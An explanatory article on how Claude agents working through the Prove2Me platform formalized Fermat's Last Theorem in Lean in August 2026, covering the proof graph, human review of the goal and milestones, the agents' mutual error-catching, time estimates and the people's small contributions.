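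The old card and its proof-sketch are still correct parts of the record. The proof-sketch shows what would follow from `gotsman_linial`, but since that statement is false, the proof-sketch can never close its parent. The agents could repair the mistake without changing the work on eigenvalues, which relied on other cards.

### Finding, sharing and reusing work

Proved theorems from all missions go into a common library called Formalpedia, and any later proof can import them. Agents can search it by meaning, because the search uses the ordinary-language descriptions rather than the Lean code. This helps when two agents have chosen different names for the same idea. The platform instructs agents to search before they post anything and to reuse an existing theorem if there is one.

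A project on matrix multiplication shows how much a later mission can reuse. Its goal is to prove an upper bound of 2.3737 on the exponent that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. The usual school method has exponent 3. An earlier mission covered an older bound of 2.375477, and Prove2Me already held the definitions and many of the tools from that work. The new goal uses the same definition of the exponent and changes only the theorem's name and the number.

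Contributors earn credit when they prove an open theorem and when later proofs import a statement they posted. Chen and colleagues compare this to citation. The credit gives people a reason to post general lemmas that others can use, though it probably mattered little in the Fermat run, where one company ran all the agents.

Search can't prevent every duplicate. If two agents start on the same lemma at the same time, neither will find the other's version, and they may end up with incompatible definitions, as in the combinatorics project.

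Prove2Me tries to prevent this with milestones. Each formalization project on the platform, called a mission, has a human captain who sets its goal and draws up an ordered list of intermediate results, the milestones. Each milestone is stated in ordinary language, usually copied word for word from the source. Once a card gives the correct Lean version, the captain links the milestone to it. Agents work from this list and use the linked card instead of writing their own version. The list also gives agents intermediate goals on the way to the final theorem when a proof is long.

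For example, the Huang project had four milestones, including Cauchy's theorem and the eigenvalues of Aₙ. The smaller lemma about minus signs only helped with the proof-sketch. Agents can add any number of such lemmas between the milestones without asking the captain.

The graph shows that a card is open, but not, for example, that three agents have already tried induction and got stuck at the same place. Each mission therefore has a discussion channel where agents report progress, partial results and lessons. In a project on matrix completion, two agents used the channel to tell each other how far they had got.

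Nobody on the platform has to assign the work, because an agent can pick an open card without knowing what all the others are doing. Anthropic found the graph particularly useful for limiting the effects of fading memory, because agents used it to decide what to prove next. An agent that has lost its earlier context can look up the state of the project instead of relying on its own notes. Chen and colleagues write that most earlier research studied teams with an orchestrator, and they treat the best way to coordinate such independent agents as an open question.

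### What people have to check

A mission can still prove a different theorem from the one its captain had in mind, because the kernel can't check what a statement means. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even if an AI writes all the code. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics.

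A project can have thousands of statements, too many for anyone to read them all, so people on Prove2Me review only a mission's core, which consists of the goal, the definitions it rests on and the milestones. The captain fixes this core in advance, and agents can add any other lemmas they need.

The review includes a read-back, in which an independent agent explains in ordinary language what a Lean statement means. A person can then compare the explanation with the source. If the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem left out the requirement that the numbers be positive, the read-back should describe a claim about all natural numbers, and the mistake would be easy to spot. A read-back can still miss a mistake, since the agent writing it may overlook the same detail as the agent that wrote the Lean code.

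Some choices also take knowledge of the subject. The source for the matrix multiplication mission gives limits that a sequence of finite constructions approaches, as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 approach 1. The corresponding property on Prove2Me requires a single finite construction that reaches a given value. A literal translation could therefore have been too strong, like saying that some number in the sequence equals 1. The mission instead requires only that every value below the limit be reached by some construction, which is enough for the final theorem.

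The lemmas outside the core can't make the goal false. Suppose agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem define "modular" so loosely that too many elliptic curves qualify. Proving that the Frey curve is modular may then be easy. But the proof also needs the opposite result, that a curve with the Frey curve's properties cannot be modular, under the same definition. That second result may now be false, in which case its card will stay open. If the agents prove both results anyway, they have a valid contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows even though their definition of "modular" differs from the standard one.

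If a definition used in the goal itself is wrong, the goal has the wrong meaning, and no proof below it can reveal the error. This is hardly a risk for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the goal of the matrix multiplication mission relies on a definition of the exponent, so someone has to read that definition carefully.

Errors in a milestone also matter to anyone who wants to reuse it. A person who imports "Mazur's theorem" from the library will expect the theorem in Mazur's paper. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the finished Fermat proof with the original papers. Some intermediate results covered only Frey curves, and others used definitions that differed from those in the papers. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error, but a reader can't assume that each theorem in the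 proof matches the published one of the same name.

### The missions of June and July 2026

Before the Fermat run, people had used Prove2Me for much smaller projects. Contributors completed several missions between mid-June and the end of July 2026, including the one on Huang's theorem. Chen and colleagues give figures for four others:

| Mission | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
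| Exact matrix completion (research paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (lecture notes) | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

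Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. The Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem limits how much computers can gain from random choices. Bandit algorithms repeatedly choose between options whose rewards are unknown.

The most striking project is the one on *Bandit Algorithms*, in which six agents wrote more Lean than the combinatorics swarm of about 30,000 agents, at a tiny fraction of its estimated cost. However, neither the agent counts nor the costs are directly comparable. The swarm's agents were mostly short-lived, while a few agents on Prove2Me could keep working for days. The costs in the table are based on an assumed $200 per person for a month's subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, so $400 means that two people took part. The combinatorics cost is an estimate based on per-token prices, and a heavy user of a subscription may consume far more computing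 than $200 would buy at those prices.

Lines of code are a poor measure too, since one agent may use ten lines for an argument that another writes in two. The projects also differed in difficulty and in how people worked with their agents.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because the models were newer, even a fair measure of cost would not show how much the platform helped. DAPLab nonetheless calls the Fermat result evidence that the environment in which agents work matters as much as the model. Neither the missions nor a single successful run can support such a precise comparison.

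Models were improving quickly. In October, the mathematician Armstrong (2026) described in *Autoformalization is now very easy* how formalizing a major theorem about the equations of fluid flow with collaborators took roughly 48 hours. The result had 414,000 lines, nearly three times as many as the bandit project produced in 13 days. In April, Armstrong had not expected to be able to formalize such research papers by the end of the year.

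The platform kept growing, and in early September its front page listed 101 completed missions and 27 open ones. One mission, on a central limit theorem for random processes called Markov chains, had 121 theorems and ten active users. Anthropic also ran a small project in which agents on three personal Claude subscriptions worked together entirely through Prove2Me. In three days, they formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

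These projects show that a few agents can use the platform to finish a paper or a textbook. The Fermat proof was about 86 times as long as the largest mission in the table, and dozens of agents had to share one graph of roughly 30,000 theorems.

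## The eleven days: how the work was split and how it advanced, 7 to 17 August 2026

A small team at Anthropic started the run in the early hours of Friday 7 August 2026. Until 10 p.m. on Monday 17 August, dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on a single Prove2Me graph. The agents ran on an internal research model that Anthropic describes as general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

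The root of the graph was added later on the first day, after the agents had begun work. Its statement, which Asher quotes in full, is that `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` for all natural numbers n, a, b and c where n is at least 3 and the others are greater than 0. People supplied that statement, and the agents wrote everything else except the files adapted from earlier projects.

The harness combined Claude Code with Prove2Me. Anthropic has not published the prompts or said exactly how many agents there were, whether that number changed during the run, or how the harness assigned roles and passed messages. Excerpts from the agents' reasoning in Anthropic's timeline show that the agents had working names, reviewed each other's statements, and sent each other objections and suggestions. One agent could hand a task to another, and some wrote progress updates for the people following the project. The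 excerpts do not show whether one agent was in charge, as the orchestrator was in the system that formalized 26 textbooks.

### How an agent found its next task

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, a look back at the August run and a report on a later one, explains the basic arrangement. Any agent could divide a statement into smaller ones, and the others could query the graph for open statements that they could start on. Together with the rules of the platform and the published excerpts, this gives a fairly clear picture of an agent's working cycle:

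1. The agent queried the platform for open statements and chose one.
2. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it.
3. The agent searched for proved theorems that it could use.
4. If the statement was within reach, the agent wrote a full proof. If not, it divided the statement with a proof-sketch.
5. The platform compiled the submission. If it passed, the card closed or its children joined the list of open statements, and the agent moved on.

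The proved theorems available in step 3 strongly influenced the proofs. On Day 9, an agent had to show that the number of elements n in a certain finite group divides the degree of a function. It found a short argument that counts the points on a circle where the function takes a given value. The group moves these points around in sets of n, so n divides their total. But the argument needs an exact count that includes repeated points, and the platform only had a theorem that the number of points is finite. A mathematician writing a paper would have cited the exact count from a textbook. The agent decided that proving the exact count would take too much work and went back to its original, longer plan.

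On the evening of Day 10, an agent dealt with a similar gap by changing the statement. It had posted a claim about modular curves whose proof needed serious analysis, and no proved card offered a starting point. The agent set the card aside "rather than sink a night into it" and wrote an algebraic version, for which the platform already had the main ingredient.

### Starting in the middle

The agents proved results in a different order from the mathematical argument. On Day 1 they proved that Taylor–Wiles primes exist, a step in modularity lifting, which comes near the end of the outline. Modularity lifting shows that a ring built from Galois representations equals a ring built from modular forms. The proof uses Taylor–Wiles primes, which are extra primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by a high power of p and meet some further conditions. The agents also proved the Frobenius density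 theorem, which guarantees that there are enough of these primes.

On Day 2 the agents finished the case of Mazur's torsion theorem that says no rational point on an elliptic curve has order 19. A rational point is one whose coordinates are fractions. Points on the curve can be added to each other, and a point has order 19 if it takes 19 copies of it to add up to zero.

The agents' argument reduces a question about infinitely many curves to a short list. Two numbers, b and c, describe any elliptic curve with a rational point of order 19, and they have to satisfy a certain equation. A formula then turns each solution into a rational point on one particular elliptic curve:

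y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15

This curve has only three rational points, which are (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity. The point (5, 9) lies on the curve because 81 + 9 = 90 and 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. Proving that there are no others is harder and had its own card. At 3:13 am, an agent reviewing the cards for this case worked through the algebra behind the formula by hand and concluded that the statements were true. The case closed later that day.

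The agents also finished the 3–5 switch by the end of Day 2. The switch replaces an elliptic curve that the argument can't handle at the prime 3 with another that has the same mod 5 representation and behaves better at 3. In the outline, it comes between the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and modularity lifting, neither of which was finished until Day 11.

### Mazur's theorem on Day 5

By Tuesday 11 August, agents were working on several of the large theorems at once. At 6:14 am, one was stuck on a step of Mazur's argument. It had to classify line bundles, which are families of lines attached to the points of a space, on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. Its geometric approach had failed, so it turned to a theorem of John Milnor's about modules, the algebraic counterpart of such bundles. Each line on its own has essentially only one bundle, so a bundle on the glued curve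 is determined by one nonzero number for each gluing point, which describes how the bundles on the two lines are joined there.

Just before 4 pm, an agent working on Langlands–Tunnell noticed that an argument by Roger Godement directly proved a statement about finite dimension, so the proof didn't need the compactness result the agent had been checking. At 6:09 pm, another agent was working out whether the prime 5 needed special treatment in modularity lifting. Neither agent had to wait for the other.

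At about 9:40 pm, the team finished the part of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs, the irreducibility of the Frey curve's mod p representation. Five hours later, after a remark from a human reviewer, an agent reread the finished statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments the team had followed. It concluded that the proof used the method of his 1977 paper on torsion points, not the one in his 1978 paper, which it believed people usually cite for the Frey curve.

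The argument uses the Jacobian of a modular curve, a group in which one can subtract one point of the curve from another, and a smaller group made from it, called the Eisenstein quotient. It also uses two special points of the modular curve, called cusps. By the agent's account, the core of the argument rests on three cards:

| Card | Statement, simplified |
|---|---|
| `8f98bed1` | The Eisenstein quotient has only finitely many rational points. |
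| `82c92ac1` | The difference between the two cusps is not zero in the quotient. |
| `4bd4a17e` | Certain points of finite order stay distinct when one reduces them modulo a prime. |

If the representation were reducible, there would be a rational point on the modular curve that reduces to one cusp modulo 3 and to the other cusp modulo a different prime. By the first card in the table, the difference between this point and a cusp has finite order in the quotient. The card on reduction then implies that the difference between the two cusps is zero, which contradicts the remaining card.

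The order of that difference is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For p = 13 the fraction is 1, so the difference is zero and the argument fails. The fraction is 5/6 for p = 11 and 4/3 for p = 17, so the difference has order 5 and 4 respectively, which gives a contradiction. The argument covers 11 and all primes from 17 up.

Each of the three statements could have its own team of agents. The finiteness theorem, which the agents called N1, was the most famous of the three. When it showed as proved, three agents noted this within 25 seconds of each other, and one called it "the milestone the whole day was about".

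### Thirty thousand theorems

Anthropic gives a running total of proved theorems at only a few points in its text. There were about 2,100 on Day 2, more than 10,000 on Day 6 and about 30,300 at the end. If these were the totals at the end of each day, the agents worked at roughly these rates:

| Period | Theorems proved | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Days 3–6 | 7,900 | 2,000 |
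| Days 7–11 | 20,300 | 4,100 |
| Whole run | 30,300 | 2,750 |

Over the whole run, the agents proved a theorem about every 30 seconds. The rates for separate periods are less certain because the times of the counts are missing, but the pace rises whether the total passed 10,000 early or late on Day 6. If it passed early, the agents averaged about 2,600 theorems a day on Days 3–5 and 3,400 a day from Day 6 on.

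This has several possible explanations. Splitting the large theorems gave agents more open statements to work on, and they could use each proved theorem in later proofs. The team may also have added agents, or the statements may have become smaller. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

The number of theorems is also a poor measure of mathematical progress. On average, a card in the final proof takes up about 440 lines, including boilerplate, and its proof contains about 18 smaller lemmas. But one proof from Day 10 ran to 7,300 lines and counted as one theorem.

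The final theorem uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 proved theorems, leaving about 800, or less than 3%, unused. This is a small share for a project in which nobody had planned most of the statements in advance. The figure excludes failed proofs and statements that agents abandoned before proving, so it does not measure how much of the agents' effort was wasted.

### The rewired graph on Day 7

Anthropic's chart of the run shows the number of proved theorems falling on Day 7, although the agents had lost no work. The chart counts only theorems in the final theorem's dependency tree, and the tree's structure changed that day.

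A change of route can cause such a drop. Suppose a theorem's proof-sketch has 400 proved cards beneath it that nothing else uses, and an agent finds a better argument that needs only 50 cards, 20 of them already proved. If the new proof-sketch replaces the old one, the 400 cards leave the tree and 20 join it, so the count falls by 380. But only 30 cards are now open on this branch, and the 400 theorems remain on the platform for anyone who can use them.

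On Prove2Me, submitted proof-sketches are permanent, but a theorem can have more than one proof. Judging by their labels, the agents seem to have replaced statements often. One branch that closed on Day 9 contained cards labelled "E1 ed.3" and "P2 v6", apparently the third and sixth versions. Less than three hours before the branch closed, an agent found that one of its statements was false. The team corrected it and proved the whole branch without stopping work elsewhere.

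Proving a theorem a different way leaves the cards above that theorem unchanged. Changing a definition takes much more work, because every statement that uses the old one needs a new card.

### Steps that were ready but still open

On Day 8 the agents proved the central step of Ribet's level lowering. The level of a modular form is a whole number that measures its complexity, and Ribet showed how to remove primes from it without changing the mod p representation. In the central step, he relates two kinds of curve to switch from one prime to another. The rest of level lowering still relied on statements the agents had not yet proved.

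The Eichler–Shimura congruence links the coefficients of a modular form to the behaviour of a curve modulo a prime. The agents had divided the part they needed into sixteen steps. By day 9, all sixteen were in place, but they depended on one foundational result that was still open.

When agents work with proof-sketches, it is normal for them to assemble a result before all its ingredients are proved. On Day 10, an agent working on modular curves reported that it had already compiled the assembly of a larger card, though one ingredient still lacked a proof. Once that ingredient was proved, the assembly would need no further mathematics.

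### How long the agents thought it would take

The agents kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take. On the morning of Day 5, the estimate for the rest of Mazur's theorem was "1–3 weeks". At about 3:30 pm it fell to "days to ≈a week", and the agents finished the last part six hours later.

Other estimates were also far off, and mostly too high:

| Day | Part of the proof | Estimate | What happened |
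|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A lemma about semistable elliptic curves | days | An agent found that it needed Ribet's level lowering |
| 4 | Ribet's level lowering | months | Closed seven days later |
| 5 | The rest of Mazur's theorem | 1–3 weeks | Closed the same evening |
| 10 | A step of Langlands–Tunnell | weeks | Closed in 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 10 | Integrality of certain coefficients | medium to large | Turned out to follow in a few lines from two proved lemmas |

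These examples can't show how accurate the estimates were on average, because Claude chose most of the excerpts, and chose them around important or striking moments. A step that took exactly as long as expected was unlikely to be included.

The Langlands–Tunnell step is the clearest case of an estimate made without accounting for existing work. At noon on Day 10, a Sunday, one agent handed another a statement about automorphic representations, which generalize modular forms. The estimate in the plan was "weeks". The second agent submitted a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted at 2:16 pm on the first try. The second agent said it had been so quick mainly because a proof it had written on Friday "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". Another agent's card that depended on the result closed four minutes after the proof was accepted.

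The difficult part was already finished, but it was in the proof of another statement, and the estimate did not account for it. A search can find a useful theorem, but noticing that one theorem's proof contains most of another's is much harder. It helped that the same agent worked on both.

In a simpler example, an agent expected the integrality statement to be a fairly large job until a reviewer pointed out that two already-proved lemmas were almost enough. The agent checked this on the platform and lowered its estimate, but it had not yet finished the proof.

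The estimate of one to three weeks for Mazur's theorem may also have been wrong because the agents did not specify whether they meant weeks of work for one agent or for the whole team. One to three weeks is 168 to 504 hours. If 30 agents, a number chosen only for illustration, could divide that work perfectly, they would finish in about 6 to 17 hours, which is close to what happened. No real task divides so neatly, but an estimate based on how long one agent needs will be much too long for a large team whose work is easy to divide.

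The estimate for the Day 4 lemma was wrong in the opposite direction. The lemma was supposed to take days, but an agent checking the estimate at 11:28 pm saw that the proposed proof used Ribet's theorem. The argument needed a prime that divides the discriminant, a number attached to every elliptic curve, with an exponent that is not a multiple of p. For a general semistable curve (one whose behaviour at every prime is reasonably mild), finding such a prime seemed to require level lowering, which is what Ribet's theorem provides.

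The agent found a shortcut for the Frey curve, whose discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸. In the discriminant, the exponent of any odd prime is a multiple of 2p, so only 2 can have an exponent that isn't a multiple of p. The exponent of 2 is 8 less than a multiple of 2p, and since p is odd, it doesn't divide 8, so this exponent is never a multiple of p. This argument covers the only curve that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, but it doesn't prove the lemma as the agents had stated it.

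A card that looks small can thus contain one of the deepest theorems in the project, while another that looks like weeks of work may be nearly done. An agent can only find out how much work a card needs by working out a proof in some detail. The number of open cards is an unreliable guide to the time remaining, so agents had to keep revising their plan as they split statements and searched the library.

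### The last day

On the morning of Monday 17 August, three of the largest theorems were still open. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem closed at 11:05 am, when the platform accepted a proof of its last missing piece, the cuspidal case. The platform then closed the theorem itself and the card that connects it to the rest of the argument. Modularity lifting and Ribet's level lowering remained open for another eleven hours.

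Agents were still correcting details that afternoon. At 3:29 pm, one reviewed a step it had rated as large and found that a condition it had worried about was unnecessary, so the step only required combining existing cards. At 5:51 pm, another was writing new statements for its own work. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent found a mistake in its own review of a lemma and prepared a correction.

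The platform accepted a proof of the last open statement under the root, and within seconds it closed every remaining card above that statement, including level lowering, modularity lifting and, at 10:00:57 pm Eastern Time, Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic does not say what the last statement was, but it must have been beneath both level lowering and modularity lifting, since proving it allowed the platform to close both.

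Two of the deepest parts of the proof were finished in the same minute. This can happen because a theorem on Prove2Me stays open as long as any statement beneath it is open, so large theorems tend to close very late. Suppose that 99.9% of all cards have proofs and that the gaps are spread at random. A theorem with 100 cards beneath it then has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of having no gap. For a theorem with 10,000 cards, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Real gaps are not random, and theorems that share cards are more likely to close together.

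The closing time of a large theorem is therefore a poor guide to when agents did the work. Many pieces of level lowering and modularity lifting had closed days before. The proofs that joined them were also ready, so the platform only had to update its records after the last acceptance. Lean had already checked how each proof used the statements below it, whereas a team that assembles the parts at the end might discover only then that two of them do not fit.

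The same arrangement has a weakness at the end. Dozens of agents can work at full speed while thousands of statements are open, but when only one is left, most of them have nothing to prove under the root. Unless several agents try the last statement at once or someone splits it again, the finishing time depends on how long one agent takes to prove it.

The agents learned of the result by querying the platform. Thirty-nine seconds after the platform accepted the last proof, one agent saw that the number of open statements under the root had fallen to zero and decided to check the root every ten seconds. Over the next minute, four others read the root's status. At 10:04 pm, an agent was confused to find the root's last open step marked as proved, because its survey of the graph had begun before the cascade and still showed that step as open. At 10:19 pm, another decided to query the root again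 before reporting "a momentous claim".

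## How the agents caught one another's errors

Lean's kernel stops a wrong step in a proof, however small. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But the kernel gives little help to an agent trying to prove a false statement. It rejects every attempt, just as it rejects an unfinished proof of a true statement, and the error messages may look much the same. The agent can spend days on the statement before it suspects that the statement is false rather than difficult to prove.

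A false statement also wastes the time of agents working on other statements. If a proof-sketch divides a theorem into six statements and one is false, agents can prove the other five, but the theorem stays unproved. If someone then has to divide it differently, those five proofs may be useless. Chen and colleagues write that a flawed statement contaminates everything above it, because every proof-sketch that imports it inherits the error. In the August run any agent could split a statement, as Martin notes, so any agent could also post a false one.

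Whether checking statements in advance saves time depends on how many are false and how much work each false one wastes. Suppose, for illustration, that one new statement in 20 is false and that an agent spends four hours on each false one before giving up. The average loss is then 12 minutes per statement. A ten-minute review that catches four out of five false statements saves a little under ten minutes per statement, so it roughly breaks even. If each false statement also wastes eight hours of other agents' work, the average loss rises to 36 minutes and the same review saves about 29.

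### Reviews before the proving started

Anthropic reports that in the Fermat run, the usual check that a statement was true as written caught several false ones early. Prove2Me also offers formal disproofs and read-backs, but the reviews in the published excerpts are informal, with the reviewer working through the mathematics in its own reasoning, often from memory.

On the morning of Day 7, for example, an agent checked another agent's statement about the Jacobian of a modular curve, which said that two operations, applied one after the other, multiply everything by p. The reviewer recalled a result of Ribet's that one operation amounts to a permutation of a finite set of points, and worked out that the other amounts to p times the inverse permutation. The permutations cancel and leave p, so the statement was true if the reviewer had remembered Ribet's result correctly. The reviewer was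 "fairly confident" that it had.

Agents sometimes misremembered facts and needed a second way to check them. On Day 8, one agent had proposed a test case for Ribet's level lowering that involved the number of supersingular elliptic curves (a special, rare kind) modulo 11. The proposal gave this number as 2, but an agent looking at it remembered 1. By a known formula, dividing 1 by the number of symmetries of each curve and adding the results gives (11 − 1)/24, or 5/12. A single curve can't give this total, because 5/12 is not 1 divided by a whole number. The agent noticed the mismatch and then recalled that there are two such curves. They have 6 and 4 symmetries, and 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

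Less than an hour later, an agent computed that a symmetry of a modular curve leaves certain points where they are. The result contradicted a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper, so the agent redid the computation and found a twist it had missed.

A true statement can still be useless if nothing can meet its assumptions. On Day 7, an agent planning a proof noticed that the statement to be proved allowed any whole number i, although its assumptions could hold only if p − 1 divides 2i. For p = 7, they can hold for i = 3 but not for i = 1, where the statement is true only because nothing meets its assumptions. This was harmless, since the statement also covered the values of i for which the assumptions could hold. If they could never hold, the statement would pass a check for truth, but an agent that later tried to apply it would be unable to.

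### A wrong claim, a wrong label and two false statements

At 2:48 am on Day 3, an agent was working on a proof about modular functions, written as power series in a variable q. Its plan relied on the claim that the denominators in each series are bounded, which would mean that one suitable whole number clears them all. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong. The first agent checked the function 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard modular function whose series starts with 1/q. With only that first term, the function becomes

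1/(p/q + 1) = q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

For p = 5, the denominators are 5, 25, 125 and so on, and no single whole number clears all of them. The other terms of j have whole-number coefficients, so they do not change this.

The agent gave up its route but noted that the statement might still be true. The mistake was in the plan, not on the card, so a formal disproof on the platform could not have helped, and another agent had to know the plan to find the mistake.

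On Day 4, the mistake was in the estimate that the lemma about semistable elliptic curves would take "days". The agent checking the estimate followed the suggested proof to its end. If the lemma failed for some curve, the curve's mod p representation would come from a cusp form of weight 2 and level 1, and no such form exists. But lowering the level to 1 requires Ribet's theorem. The check did not find the lemma false, so a reviewer who checked only whether the lemma was true could have missed the mistake.

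At 10:10 am on Day 9, agents discovered that the statement on a card they called K1 was false as written. By 12:54 pm they had corrected it and proved the entire branch that contained it. To make the correction, they had to write a new card and replace any proof-sketch that had imported K1. Proofs that did not rely on K1 stayed valid, which may be why the repair took only 2 hours and 44 minutes. But Anthropic does not say what K1 claimed or how much of the branch had already been proved that morning, so the repair may also have been small.

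Early on Day 11, a reviewer passed a false lemma about what it called "model domination". Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had, in its own words, "argued instead of computed". Nobody had yet written a proof of the lemma. The reviewer reported its mistake in an update at 7:54 am.

A reviewer who argues in general terms can easily rely on an assumption that the author also had in mind but never wrote down. Computing a particular case tests the statement as written. However, one case that works does not show that the statement holds in general, so a reviewer needs both methods.

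### Cancelling on the wrong side

Another failed review was discovered at 8:25 pm that day, about an hour and a half before the agents completed the proof of the final theorem. An agent had objected to a lemma, and the reviewer that had approved it rechecked its own argument.

The lemma was about maps between abelian varieties, which generalize elliptic curves to higher dimensions and whose points can also be added. Multiplying a point by r means adding r copies of it. Under the lemma, two maps F and G are the same if r·F(x) = r·G(x) for every point x. The reviewer had accepted this as simply cancelling r.

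Cancelling a nonzero factor works for ordinary numbers, but not in every kind of arithmetic. Modulo 4, for instance, 2 × 1 = 2 × 3, because 6 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, but 1 and 3 are not equal modulo 4.

The reviewer had a valid rule in mind, but it applies to maps in the opposite order. Angles on a circle model this better than arithmetic modulo 4, because every angle is the double of another, yet two different angles can have the same double. For example, 10° and 190° both double to 20°.

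- **Doubling before the maps:** Suppose that F(2x) = G(2x) for every angle x. Since every angle can be written as 2x, F and G agree everywhere.
- **Doubling after the maps:** Suppose that 2F(x) = 2G(x) for every x. F and G can still differ. If F(x) = x and G(x) = x + 180°, doubling gives 2x and 2x + 360°, which are the same angle, but F and G do not agree anywhere.

In the lemma, the multiplication came after the maps. This order was easy to misread because the agents' Lean notation lists maps in the order they apply, which put the multiplication on the right. Mathematicians usually write the first map on the right, so in their notation the multiplication would come first.

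The reviewer then checked whether the lemma could be true for another reason. It would be true if both maps respected addition, meaning F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y) and the same for G. On the circle, let D(x) = F(x) − G(x), so 2D(x) = 0 for every x. Any angle x is 2y for some y, so D(x) = D(2y) = 2D(y) = 0, and F and G are equal.

But the lemma did not require this of all its maps. It allowed shifts like the one by 180°, and the objecting agent had already pointed to such examples. The reviewer concluded that it had been "wrong on two counts" and decided to post a correction.

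Two and a half hours earlier, an agent had made the same mistake while checking one of its own statements. It noticed it was cancelling on the wrong side and rearranged the calculation so that the multiplication came first. Anthropic does not say whether this was the same agent.

To prove the false lemma by cancelling, an agent would have had to prove in Lean that multiplication by r never sends two different points to the same point, which isn't true. The danger was that attempts to prove the lemma could delay the project when few statements were left.

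### How well the reviews worked

The excerpts show that agents found errors in each other's work, including some that a reviewer had missed. They aren't evidence of how often this happened, because Claude mostly picked striking moments. A dramatic correction is more likely to be included than a routine review or a false statement that kept an agent busy for a day.

Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them either. Anyone can check the power series from Day 3 or the cancellation error by hand, but there is only the agents' own account of K1 and the "model domination" lemma. The finished proof does not depend on any of this. Xena reports that Buzzard has compiled it and run a separate checking tool on it, so errors that the reviewers missed wasted time but left no gap in the proof.

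Caution is also warranted because the writing and reviewing agents ran on the same model and may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of single agents might add up to unwanted results in a group. If each reviewer misses one false statement in ten, two reviewers will both miss one in a hundred if their blind spots are unrelated, but one in ten if their blind spots are identical. The repeated cancellation slip suggests that the agents shared some blind spots. They did not share all of them, since in both failed reviews on Day 11 another agent saw what the reviewer had missed.

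Prove2Me keeps every statement and disproof, so much of the data for a proper measurement should already exist. A statement with a complete proof is true, so any false ones must be among the cards that never closed. The number of those cards would put an upper limit on the number of false statements, but Anthropic has published only the totals of theorems proved and used.

Evaluating the reviews would require every verdict, including wrongful rejections of true statements. One could measure the work wasted on false statements from the times when agents posted, reviewed and refuted each one, and the tokens they spent on it in between.

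Researchers could also test reviewers by giving them proved statements, some with an assumption removed so that a known counterexample applies, and counting how many of the altered ones they catch. Asher's audit of the published proof used a two-step procedure that would suit such a test. One agent compared part of a paper with the Lean code, and a second checked the first agent's report against both and looked for anything the first had missed. The second step led to corrections, and counting these would give a rough error rate for the first. The audit covered finished theorems, so it tested how well they match the literature rather than whether they are true.

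Two independent reviews of the same statements would make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one agent finds 40 false statements and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second agent has caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If its 30 are also 60% of all the false statements, there are 50 in total. Together the agents have found 46, so they have missed about four. If both agents run on the same model, they have probably missed more, because they tend to overlook the same things.

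## What people contributed

In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude had worked "largely autonomously" for eleven days. According to the more exact timeline Anthropic published with the proof, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commented on priorities, and offered encouragement during the run. They wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

Anthropic quotes or describes five of these contributions individually:

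| What people wrote | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Day 1 | It became the root of the graph |
| "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" | Undated | Unknown |
| "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon" | Undated, presumably by Day 5 | Agents finished the theorem on Day 5 |
| A reviewer's remark about which of Mazur's arguments the proof uses | By 2:51 am on Day 6 | An agent reread the finished proof and agreed |
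| A question in the team's chat about whether the whole theorem was now formalized | 10:25 pm on Day 11 | An agent wrote a careful status report |

The two instructions came from Tianyi Peng, who started the project. Anthropic seems to quote them as examples of his "occasional" instructions, though The Next Web reported them under the heading "Human input was two sentences".

The table also lacks the instructions the agents received at the start. They were working before the root was on the platform, so they must have learned their goal some other way. Anthropic has not published those prompts.

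### The Jacobian and Mazur's theorem

Peng's first instruction was about how to define the Jacobian, the group built from a curve's points. Over the complex numbers, mathematicians can construct it largely with calculus as a torus, a doughnut shape usually of higher dimension. They can also construct it as a scheme, an object built from polynomial equations. Unlike the torus, a scheme can be studied modulo a prime such as 3.

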